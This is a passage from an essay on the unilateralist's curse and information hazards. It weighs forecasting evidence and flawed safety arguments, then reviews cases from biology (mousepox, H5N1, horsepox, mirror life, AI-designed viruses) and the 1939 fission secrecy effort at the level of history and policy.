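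In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) accepts that survivors see an unusually calm history but argues that their survival is also evidence that the danger is low. He finds that the two effects cancel out.

On an imaginary planet, for example, each eruption has a 50% chance of ending life. Its inhabitants find five eruptions in the past 20 ages, a rate of 25%, and wonder whether the true rate might be 40%. Surviving planets with a true rate of 40% typically have a record of only 25%, because planets with more eruptions tend to have died. Given survival, the record therefore favours a true rate of 40% over 25% by about 2.2 to 1. But a planet has only a 1.2% chance of surviving 20 ages at the 40% rate, compared with 6.9% at the 25% rate, so survival itself favours the lower rate by 6 to 1. Together, the record and survival favour 25%, the observed rate, by about 2.7 to 1.

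The dispute is about whether people may treat their own survival as evidence. Thomas thinks they may, because what someone should believe depends on the evidence she has, even if she could not have had any other. In a simple case like this one, his argument is convincing. It gives us more reason to trust the geological record on asteroids and volcanoes, but there is no such record for engineered viruses. For new technologies, the short record is a much bigger problem than any bias in it.

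### The chance that the argument is wrong

Armstrong remarks that theories matter more when past experience is less useful. Unfortunately, theories can be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, this is really the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound, with ¬A meaning that it is not. The overall probability is then:

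P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times what the report states, and almost all of it comes from that possibility.

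The true error rate is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations, even though such errors can kill. Experts can also calculate correctly with the wrong model. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

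A safety argument for a particle collider on Long Island put the chance of one type of disaster below two in a billion per year of operation. The argument had around 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers objected that the argument ignored observation selection. They corrected for it and still found the risk tiny. Thomas disputes the reasoning behind such corrections, so experts disagree even about what counts as a mistake.

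The same reasoning could change the Lisbon director's mind. She puts the chance of an attack at one in two thousand, which makes the expected harm 5,000 lives and the expected benefit 8,000. If there is a 5% chance that she has overlooked something important, and the chance of an attack in that case is one in a hundred, her overall estimate rises to nearly one in a thousand. The expected harm rises to 9,750 lives, which is more than the expected benefit, so publishing no longer looks worthwhile.

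One objection is that this could forbid anything, because any argument for safety might be flawed. Ord and colleagues reply that an act such as dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The director's case is different because her paper could plausibly lead to an attack. But silence has its dangers too, and if she allows for mistakes about one option, she should allow for them about the other.

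### What forecasting research shows

Forecasters get the feedback that the directors lack, at least on questions that are answered soon. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which explored whether their skill could help with questions that take a century to answer. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters (people who had excelled at predicting shorter-term events) and 80 experts estimated various risks up to 2100. They worked alone, then in teams with their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. A catastrophe meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives the median estimates.

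| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between the two groups, and experience will also be slow to show which is right. If the risk of catastrophe is spread evenly over the period, ten years without one would be only about 1.02 times as likely on the superforecasters' estimates as on the other group's.

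In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, scored the forecasts on questions that already had answers. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found no clear difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts, and no link between a person's accuracy and how worried they were about the long run. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

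Benjamin Todd (2026) found a similar pattern in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more bullish than most, yet he predicted that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

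AI systems have become good forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professionals with the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. Bots could make it much cheaper to forecast thousands of short-run questions, but their forecasts about catastrophes, like people's, can rarely be checked against outcomes.

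Short-run accuracy is some evidence of good habits, such as using base rates and revising forecasts when the facts change. It is little evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. A common scoring rule squares the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When an event doesn't happen, a forecast of 40% scores 0.16 and one of 30% scores 0.09, and a hundred questions are usually enough to identify the better forecaster. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% score 0.0001 and 0.000001, which are nearly identical. The disagreement about engineered pathogens is entirely within this range.

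Some forecasting errors do carry over to estimates of risk. A forecaster who thought that a dangerous AI capability was decades away probably gave a low estimate of the harm it could do before 2100. If the capability arrives early, that estimate needs revising, but the size of the revision depends on whether the same progress also helps defenders. The missed AI forecasts are therefore a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' figure of 0.38%, but not a reason to adopt the experts' 3%.

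### Substitutes for feedback

Near misses are more common than disasters, but reports of them make up for the missing evidence only if investigators work out why each failure stopped where it did and how easily it could have gone further. Suppose a certain type of laboratory has had 12 serious containment failures in 30 years, none of which started an outbreak. If each had a 5% chance of starting one, the risk was about 2% a year, but the 5% is a judgement. With 95% confidence, the 12 harmless failures rule out only a chance above 22% each, which would mean a risk of nearly 9% a year. Counting the years without an outbreak already gives a limit of about 10% a year, so counting the failures as well adds little.

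People can also take a near miss as reassurance. Hot gas had damaged the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, and managers had grown more comfortable with the damage because those shuttles returned safely. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers warned against the launch. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that they had no large statistical trials to support their warning, and argues that rough and contested expert judgements are unavoidable when doing nothing is itself a choice.

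Related questions that can be answered soon can provide more evidence than decades of waiting. If pessimists give a 60% chance that a sixth laboratory will find the cattle virus result within two years, and optimists give 20%, a discovery in that time favours the pessimists by 3 to 1. That is stronger evidence than the 50 clean years in the earlier example, but it concerns how soon attackers might find the result, not what they would do with it. The benefits of publication are easier to test, because the Lisbon director could predict whether vaccine makers will start work within a year of receiving the finding and then check.

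For questions that would not be resolved soon, the organisers of the tournament used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what another skilled group will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method in *Reciprocal Scoring* on questions that did have answers, and forecasters were about as accurate as when they were rewarded according to the actual outcomes. The method gives forecasters a reason to think carefully instead of guessing or showing off. But if both groups make the same mistake, both earn full marks, so the method is weakest where everyone relies on the same theory.

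Written predictions keep people from misremembering what they expected. A director who recorded a few hundred forecasts about grants, experiments and colleagues' decisions would learn whether she tends to be too optimistic, which she needs to know to imagine how others would vote. Before a major decision, her team could also try what Kahneman and Klein call a premortem, in which everyone assumes that the plan has ended in disaster and spends two minutes writing down why. This brings out doubts that people tend to suppress once a group has committed itself. Hogarth and colleagues recommend simulations, which can give people years of imitation experience in an afternoon. Simulations work well for showing what a known probability means in practice, but they can't show how likely a real attack is, because the designer decides how often the simulated one happens.

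Outside review deals most directly with the possibility of a flawed argument. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations, seeking independent arguments for the same conclusion, and having a "red" team argue for danger against a "blue" team that tries to assess the risk objectively. Suppose a reviewer would notice two-thirds of the oversights the Lisbon director might have made, and finds none. The chance of an oversight falls from 5% to about 1.7%, the expected harm falls to about 6,600 lives, and publication looks worthwhile again. If the reviewer had the same training as the director and would notice only one oversight in ten, the expected harm would still be about 9,300 lives, and she should hold the paper back. Her decision depends on how good the reviewer is at finding this kind of mistake, and a reviewer's record with ordinary papers is weak evidence of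 that.

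## Cases from the life sciences

Since the 1970s, biologists have faced several real decisions like the one in the hypothetical cattle virus case. In the earliest, a whole field stopped work before anyone had been harmed.

### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to move genes from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Many laboratories would soon be able to use it, and nobody knew how dangerous an altered microbe might be if it escaped. Paul Berg, who had already postponed such an experiment because another scientist warned him about it, chaired a committee that published a letter in July 1974. The letter asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they could discuss the risks.

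About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most work could resume under safety rules. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal rules that ranked experiments by risk. Ornes (2026) warns against nostalgia about the meeting in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Nobel laureates argued on both sides, technical questions crowded out discussion of who would be affected, and the historian Luis Campos says that participants began to set guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability.

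Any one laboratory could have broken the pause. It held because few people could do the work, most of them knew each other and depended on the same funders, and waiting did little more than delay their research by months. But it did not bind everyone, and in the same years the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to apply the new genetics to weapons.

The epidemics that some people feared never came, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. This suggests that the scientists overestimated the risk, but not that the pause was a mistake, since they could not have known this at the time and the delay was short. Their public letter gave attackers little useful information, because it was mainly about accidents and nobody had identified a dangerous organism to make. It did alarm people living near the laboratories, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts,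 suspended some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

### Mousepox

In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that a genetic change had enabled mousepox to kill vaccinated mice. Mousepox is a relative of smallpox, so readers wondered whether the same change would let smallpox overcome the smallpox vaccine.

The team could have withheld the result, but the Australian government thought publication was safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what the change could do. Critics replied that information about manipulating smallpox could only be dangerous. Researchers at the same institution argued that the result was predictable, so nobody should have attempted the experiment. If they were right, a skilled attacker learned less from publication than it seemed, though it still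 helped people who would never have made the prediction.

Lewis and colleagues mention stories about other researchers who threw away their virus stocks after a surprising and possibly hazardous result. If the stories are true, they roughly fit the unilateralist's curse, in which several groups find something alarming and say nothing, and outsiders hear only from the group that thinks the finding worth publishing. But these are only stories, and those researchers may have found something quite different.

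Some experts think the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough against smallpox, which encouraged work on drugs. The United States approved two such drugs, in 2018 and 2021. The paper was only partly responsible, because the anthrax letters of autumn 2001 gave the American government a more urgent reason to spend money on biodefence. The warning also made the result famous. Nobody knows whether the change would have the same effect in smallpox, and the only direct test would be to make the virus. Lewis and colleagues think a finding relevant to vaccine-resistant smallpox needs a better justification than raising the alarm, since the worst outcome would threaten civilisation.

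### The H5N1 papers

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals in his lab. H5N1 seldom infects people, but it is often fatal when it does. Lewis and colleagues report 454 deaths among 860 confirmed cases since 2003, which is 53%, although they give the rate as 58%. The true rate is probably lower because mild cases often go unnoticed. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has labs in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. Either man could have posted his findings online, but both submitted them to journals.

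The US government had funded the work, and it referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which could only advise. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause in this type of research, which was planned for 60 days but lasted about a year. At the end of March the board considered revised versions and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. In the revised papers, the risks looked smaller and the benefits larger than members had thought. Both papers appeared in full within three months. The dispute returned in 2014, when the government suspended funding for some experiments of this kind. It lifted the suspension in 2017 after creating a process for vetting proposals in advance.

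Supporters argued that health officials needed to know which mutations to look for in wild birds. All the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural strains, though not together in one strain, so the same combination might have been evolving in nature. Opponents thought that the scientists had created the danger they claimed to be studying, and that publishing the sequences would make an attacker's task much easier. Lewis and colleagues describe these arguments as largely unresolved. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, by founding members of the advisory board, says that well-meaning and informed people often could not agree about such experiments because weighing risk against benefit depends on values. If so, averaging everyone's opinions would not have settled the matter.

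The board's change of mind shows what a group can gain by looking at better evidence before it decides. But the review started after the experiments were over and Fouchier had described them to an audience of virologists. By then, potential attackers could also learn from each public objection which papers experts feared most. A debate over the research proposals would have revealed much less, because there would have been no results to steal.

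### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013, the journal let the botulinum researchers withhold their sequence as a precaution because it mistakenly accepted that no antitoxin against the toxin existed. Nobody outside the team could easily check that claim until other laboratories received samples and found that an existing antitoxin worked.

Meanwhile, the team had announced an apparently untreatable poison in its published papers but withheld the data that could have corrected the alarm. This is close to the worst combination. Giving the sequence to a few laboratories that study antitoxins would probably have exposed the error sooner, at little risk. Lewis and colleagues favour at least limited disclosure in this case because the worst outcome looked more like a new terrorist weapon than a global catastrophe. Earlier weapons programmes had found even very lethal toxins hard to use for mass killing.

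This resembles a spoiler case because one team could block everyone else's work, but no other team had the material to begin with. The problem was that no one checked that team's judgement. A commentator on the later tests also worried that scientists could invoke security to hold back their competitors, and called this unethical.

### Horsepox

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a vaccination campaign eradicated the disease. The virus officially survives only in two secure repositories, one in the United States and one in Russia, and a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) must approve any research on it. In March 2017 the American company Tonix announced that a Canadian scientist had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA, the first time anyone had made a virus of this family that way. Horsepox does not infect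 people, but critics immediately saw that the work could help someone recreate smallpox without access to either repository.

The scientist was David Evans of the University of Alberta, and he and Tonix needed little from anyone else. The work reportedly cost about $100,000. Epstein (2023), in *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk*, uses it as an example of industry-funded work that raises such concerns, and it fell outside the American rules on dual-use research. According to Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, the university's biosafety officers approved the experiment. But biosafety concerns infections in and around a laboratory, and the main danger here was information that could spread anywhere. Inglesby reports that Evans believed the authorities "may not have fully appreciated" the possible need to regulate or approve the work. Evans sat on the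 WHO smallpox committee, but its other members heard about the project only when it was complete.

Tonix wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. Its chief executive, Seth Lederman, pointed to historical writings about Edward Jenner's original vaccine (KPBS, 2018) and thought the vaccine might have come from horsepox. Evans gave a second reason for his work, telling the WHO that it was a "stark demonstration" that someone could make smallpox the same way. Inglesby rejects this justification because it would allow scientists to create almost any new danger to prove that it exists.

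Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity scholar at George Mason University, argues in *A Critical Analysis of the Scientific and Commercial Rationales* that the scientific basis for a horsepox vaccine is weak and the business case weaker. In Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight*, he points out that the United States already stockpiled a newer vaccine without the heart side effects that had prompted the search for a safer one. The government had recently signed a contract worth up to $532 million for more of it and showed no interest in paying for a rival. Later events have mostly supported his argument. American regulators licensed the newer vaccine in 2019, and health services used it widely against mpox in 2022.

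The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a sample of horsepox and later said it would have been willing to share it, so even someone who fully accepted the case for a vaccine could have pursued it more simply, without the synthesis. Inglesby thinks wider consultation at the design stage might have revealed this. Such consultation would not have required anyone to agree about the probability of an attack.

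The best defence of the paper is that it would give an attacker little help. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, conclude that building such viruses is difficult and would remain so after publication, which limits misuse by some types of attacker. They add that a successful vaccine could qualify for incentives that the United States offers developers of defences against biological threats. Some virologists also thought the paper was not a major technical advance. But Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist on the WHO committee, said that it contained things he would not have known how to do. An attacker with his level of skill would be in the "Goldilocks zone", able to use the work but perhaps not to invent it. The defence is therefore sound if the attacker is an amateur, but much weaker if the attacker is a well-staffed group.

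A committee of editors and outside experts at the publisher PLOS nevertheless agreed unanimously that the benefits outweighed the risks. It reasoned that the paper used known methods and gave no new information specifically enabling the creation of smallpox. Koblentz calls this misleading, because the researchers were the first to overcome certain obstacles for this family of viruses. *PLOS One* published the paper in January 2018, although scientists and public health experts had written to the publisher to oppose it and other journals had already rejected it, at least partly on security grounds.

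Lewis (2018) asks in *Horsepox synthesis* whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse. He worries that one scientist in a hundred might pursue work that all of them ought to leave alone. If each of a hundred scientists independently has a 1% chance of misjudging such a project and going ahead, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

Whether the horsepox case fits the unilateralist's curse depends on which decision one looks at. There is no good evidence that other virologists considered doing the experiment and declined because they thought it harmful. Perhaps several did, or perhaps nobody else had a reason to try. Tonix also hoped to sell a vaccine, so commercial interest may have motivated the project as much as an honest overestimate of the public benefit did.

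The argument is stronger for publication. Any of several journals could print the paper, and as Inglesby observes, one willing journal was enough. In the model of the curse, a single journal has a 15.9% chance of wrongly accepting a paper worth −1. If the authors can try three journals in turn, the chance that one accepts it rises to about 40%. Careful review at each journal lowers these figures, but the chance of acceptance still grows with every new submission. The committee's unanimous vote is less reassuring than it sounds, because the members judged the same manuscript together and could easily have shared a mistake.

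Koblentz had warned in *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) that the main danger was that synthesis would become routine. If laboratories around the world started building viruses related to smallpox for good purposes, more people would acquire the skills to make smallpox itself. In January 2020 Tonix announced that it had synthesised vaccinia, another relative, and Koblentz noted in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020) that almost nobody reacted. The muted reaction suggests that the earlier protests had created no lasting norm, though one more virus from the same company is not the worldwide trend Koblentz had warned about.

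Critics had objected publicly in 2017, months before the paper appeared, but did not prevent its publication. Tonix had already announced the synthesis, so it was no longer a secret that this could be done. Once the paper was out, critics faced a dilemma, because rebutting the claim that a dangerous paper contains nothing new means pointing out what is new in it. Their criticism at that stage could not undo publication, but it probably added little danger, since the paper was already available to everyone, and it produced detailed proposals for reviewing such work earlier.

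### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms. No one has made one, and WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) puts the ability to do so at least a decade away.

The idea attracted scientists partly because it seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes early proposals to use mirror organisms as a self-contained system that would not interact with other life. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists recommended the idea to the US National Science Foundation, which awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells. Funders in China and Europe supported related work. John Glass, who attended the 2019 meeting, told Ornes that no immunologist or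 infectious disease specialist was in the room.

Such a specialist might have asked what would happen if immune systems failed to recognise mirror bacteria. The viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check might not control them either, so they could spread through soil and water and infect people, animals and plants. Chemists had briefly raised the danger in 1992, but hardly anyone followed it up while the technology seemed remote.

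Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, began to study the problem with funding from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he privately described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman found none, and neither did the ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists he consulted. By early 2024 a larger group was asking experts to disprove the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined the group and gave up her plans to make such cells.

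This outside review was useful because an immunologist is likely to notice mistakes that a chemist would miss. But people who came to share the concern could co-author the warning, while those who didn't had less reason to stay involved, so agreement among the authors is weaker evidence than you would expect from their number.

In December 2024, 38 scientists published their warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*. They had already briefed the White House, the United Nations and several governments. They acknowledged that publicity draws attention to a danger and is not always the best response, but gave two reasons for going public in this case. If nobody objected, well-meaning scientists would probably end up creating mirror bacteria. And because creating them within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project, a warning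 would give attackers very little they could use soon.

These reasons depend on where the danger comes from. Suppose there is a 10% chance that well-meaning scientists will create and accidentally release mirror bacteria, and a warning would cut this to 2%. The warning then reduces the total risk unless it raises the chance of a deliberate release by more than eight percentage points. Publicity about making smallpox has no comparable benefit, because no well-meaning laboratory is likely to make smallpox without realising what it is. The Australian government's case for publishing the mousepox result falls between the two, because the government feared that another group would make the same mistake.

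The warning had an effect. Think Global Health reports that, as far as its contributors know, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped. Several American funders refuse to support such work, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025. But Ireland (2026) found in *Danger in the mirror* that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) has instead proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments.

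Some scientists think the alarm about mirror life is exaggerated or premature. Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, told Scientific American (*Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*) that mirror bacteria would compete poorly, and compared the proposed restrictions to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime 30 years later. An immunologist quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) wanted more discussion of how the immune system might respond and of the many drugs available. Ireland reports computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade immune defences is less certain. Biologists can test parts of the immune question without getting closer to creating mirror life.

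People who accept the warning still disagree about where to stop. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, the machinery a mirror cell would need to make its proteins. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China, wants to develop them because they could help to produce medicines, and he sees a large gap between a mirror ribosome and a living organism. A single well-intentioned laboratory could make the decision for everyone by building a working mirror ribosome.

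So far the warning has probably done more to reduce the danger than to advertise it, because the people most likely to build mirror bacteria were the ones who read it. Any harm from the publicity would come later, if the work becomes cheap enough for a small group, because the idea would still be well known and the technical barrier that made publicity safe would be gone. Scientists could delay that by not making the key components, as the warning recommends.

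### Viruses designed with AI

In August 2026 researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, reported in *Science* that AI had designed complete genomes for new viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria, and the team hopes to use them against infections that antibiotics can no longer cure. Kovac reports in *AI just created a virus not found in nature* that 16 of the nearly 300 designs worked. The AI's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

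In a warning published beside the paper, Thomas Inglesby, who had criticised the horsepox work, and Moritz Hanke praised the exclusion of dangerous data but pointed out that others could partly undo it with further training, though nobody knows how easily or how completely. They called for stronger oversight. By then, an editor could no longer keep the result private. Pappas notes in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the study had been online since September 2025, that the model was open-source, and that others had already adapted it for new tasks.

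The bacterial viruses themselves are unlikely to be dangerous. Critics worry more that the work proves the approach is feasible, which is an idea hazard, and that the next developer may not leave out dangerous data. That precaution was largely voluntary, so it works only while everyone with a capable model takes it. If ten groups build such models and nine leave out the data, an attacker could still use the tenth group's model.

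Opinions on how much AI adds to biological risk range widely. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, criticises both people who expect AI to invent a virus that ends civilisation and biologists, some of them expert in both AI and virus design, who dismiss the threat. He thinks that AI already helps moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, but that it can't invent wholly new ones or replace the supplies a laboratory needs, so he would concentrate on defences against familiar kinds of pandemic. Two engineers, in Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, see good reasons to continue research on AI-designed viruses, with safeguards at every stage between a computer design and a physical virus. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, cite a survey of more than 100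 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI already made biological weapons meaningfully more likely or would within two to three years.

Much of this disagreement is about facts nobody has established yet. Allison Berke of the research organisation RAND told Pappas that it is unclear how training data translate into abilities, or how quickly those abilities will improve. She also thinks American lawmakers are waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act. Such a demonstration would provide clear feedback, but it might be an outbreak.

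The warnings themselves are contentious. Kaelber says people have treated warnings from AI insiders as everything from foresight to a marketing stunt. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had sought its model's help with work that could support biological weapons. The company took them as evidence of dual-use research linked to states of concern, not as a sign that an attack was near. Capable states learn little from such publicity, since some were evidently seeking this kind of help already. It could interest less skilled attackers, but it also gives regulators and DNA suppliers a reason to prepare. It's too early to tell which effect is larger.

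### Which cases show the curse

A decision is an example of the unilateralist's curse if several people could have taken it, others held back because they expected harm, and one person's more favourable judgement determined the outcome for everyone. It is hardest to document that others held back for this reason, because scientists who decide against an experiment don't publish a paper about it. The table applies these conditions to each decision.

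| Decision | Who else could have acted | Evidence that others held back | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Any equipped laboratory | They agreed to wait | Curse avoided |
| Publishing mousepox | Unknown | Unconfirmed stories | Possible curse |
| Publishing the H5N1 papers | At least two teams | None, since both wanted to publish | Disagreement, with late oversight |
| Withholding the toxin sequence | Nobody at first | None | One unchecked mistake |
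| Making horsepox | Unknown | None documented | Weak oversight |
| Publishing horsepox | Several journals | Earlier rejections, partly over security | Good fit for the curse |
| Building mirror bacteria | Several research groups | Known projects stopped | Curse avoided so far |
| Releasing AI virus models | Other developers | Some leave out dangerous data | Disagreement, with the curse a future risk |

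Horsepox appears in two rows because different failures allowed the experiment and the paper. A rule requiring journals to respect each other's security objections might have stopped the paper, but the virus would still have existed. An earlier review might have led Evans to ask for the existing sample instead of making the virus. With H5N1, a rule against acting alone would have changed little, because neither scientist defied the board and the board eventually voted for publication.

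Even the horsepox case fits the unilateralist's curse well only if publication was harmful, which nobody has established. No known attack or licensed vaccine has come from the paper that would show whether publishing it did more harm or good. If Koblentz is right, one journal's optimism overrode the better judgement of the others. But if the PLOS committee is right, the journals that refused the paper were wrong, and it was fortunate that none of them could veto its publication.

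## Cases from nuclear physics and climate engineering

The journals that could have published the horsepox paper had no agreement to respect each other's objections. In 1939 a few physicists tried to arrange such an agreement for research that might lead to an atomic bomb, but they failed because one laboratory refused.

### Szilard's appeal and the answer from Paris

At the end of 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a uranium atom can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more atoms, and the chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been worrying about chain reactions since 1933. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with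 each other. Leading British physicists thought secrecy was alien to science, and they suspected Szilard of wanting money because he had patented his ideas.

In January 1939 Szilard took his worry about a nuclear chain reaction to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi doubted that a chain reaction would work and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

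On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was studying fission, to warn him that a cable might follow proposing a halt to publication. Fermi wrote to Paris two days later and did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French team published its finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi still thought that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority's wish and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Decades later, Bostrom and colleagues coined a phrase for this, complying in action and defying in thought.

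The cable finally went to Paris on 31 March. It proposed that physicists send papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but that the journals hold them until it was clear that printing them would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists and a laboratory in Washington promised support. Niels Bohr, the most eminent physicist involved, doubted that the secret would be kept but went along with the plan.

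Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, then added that his opinion was "to publish now". His team sent *Nature* an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate was high enough to convince many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Secrecy could work only if every capable laboratory took part, so once the French team published, Columbia had nothing left to protect and released its own papers.

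Overconfidence about the value of publishing explains only part of the French decision. The team thought nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, which was correct for the only kind of bomb anyone had then considered. Joliot-Curie believed in open science. He and his colleagues also feared losing the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. They doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have persuaded them.

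They were also misinformed. An American press release led them to believe, wrongly, that the Washington laboratory had already announced their discovery. They also assumed that scientists everywhere were racing towards the same result, when only one other group, at Columbia, had been doing a similar experiment, and that group was offering to wait.

The French estimate prompted a British physicist to warn his government, and three German scientists wrote to theirs. The estimate may also have encouraged Soviet work. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous, but that is hard to establish, because the paper alerted Hitler's enemies as well as his government, and Germany never got a reactor working.

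### Why the censorship of 1940 held

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard withheld one of his papers and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. An American admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves, since the government would do nothing.

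In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon, which is cheap and plentiful, would work in a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the result secret. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after a senior colleague at Columbia eventually took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured the same property of carbon incorrectly and turned to a rare material that they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that the war might conceivably have gone differently if Fermi had published.

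That June two physicists at Berkeley published an important step towards plutonium, a new bomb material, because they had not noticed the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had just joined a committee of the National Research Council. On his own initiative, he asked journal editors to send papers on fission to his subcommittee before printing them. The subcommittee would release the harmless papers and circulate the others to a limited number of researchers. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research, still without government involvement.

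Breit's plan worked partly because it removed the reasons for publishing anyway. Scientists abroad had already gone silent, so an American who waited was unlikely to be beaten to publication by a foreign rival. Breit also promised to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The request now came from a national scientific body, and it went to a few editors, who could stop a paper even if its author had not thought about the danger. The physicists' judgement had also changed by June 1940, when France was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

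The halt in publication itself revealed information, however. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from American journals. He concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one too.

### Rotblat's two decisions

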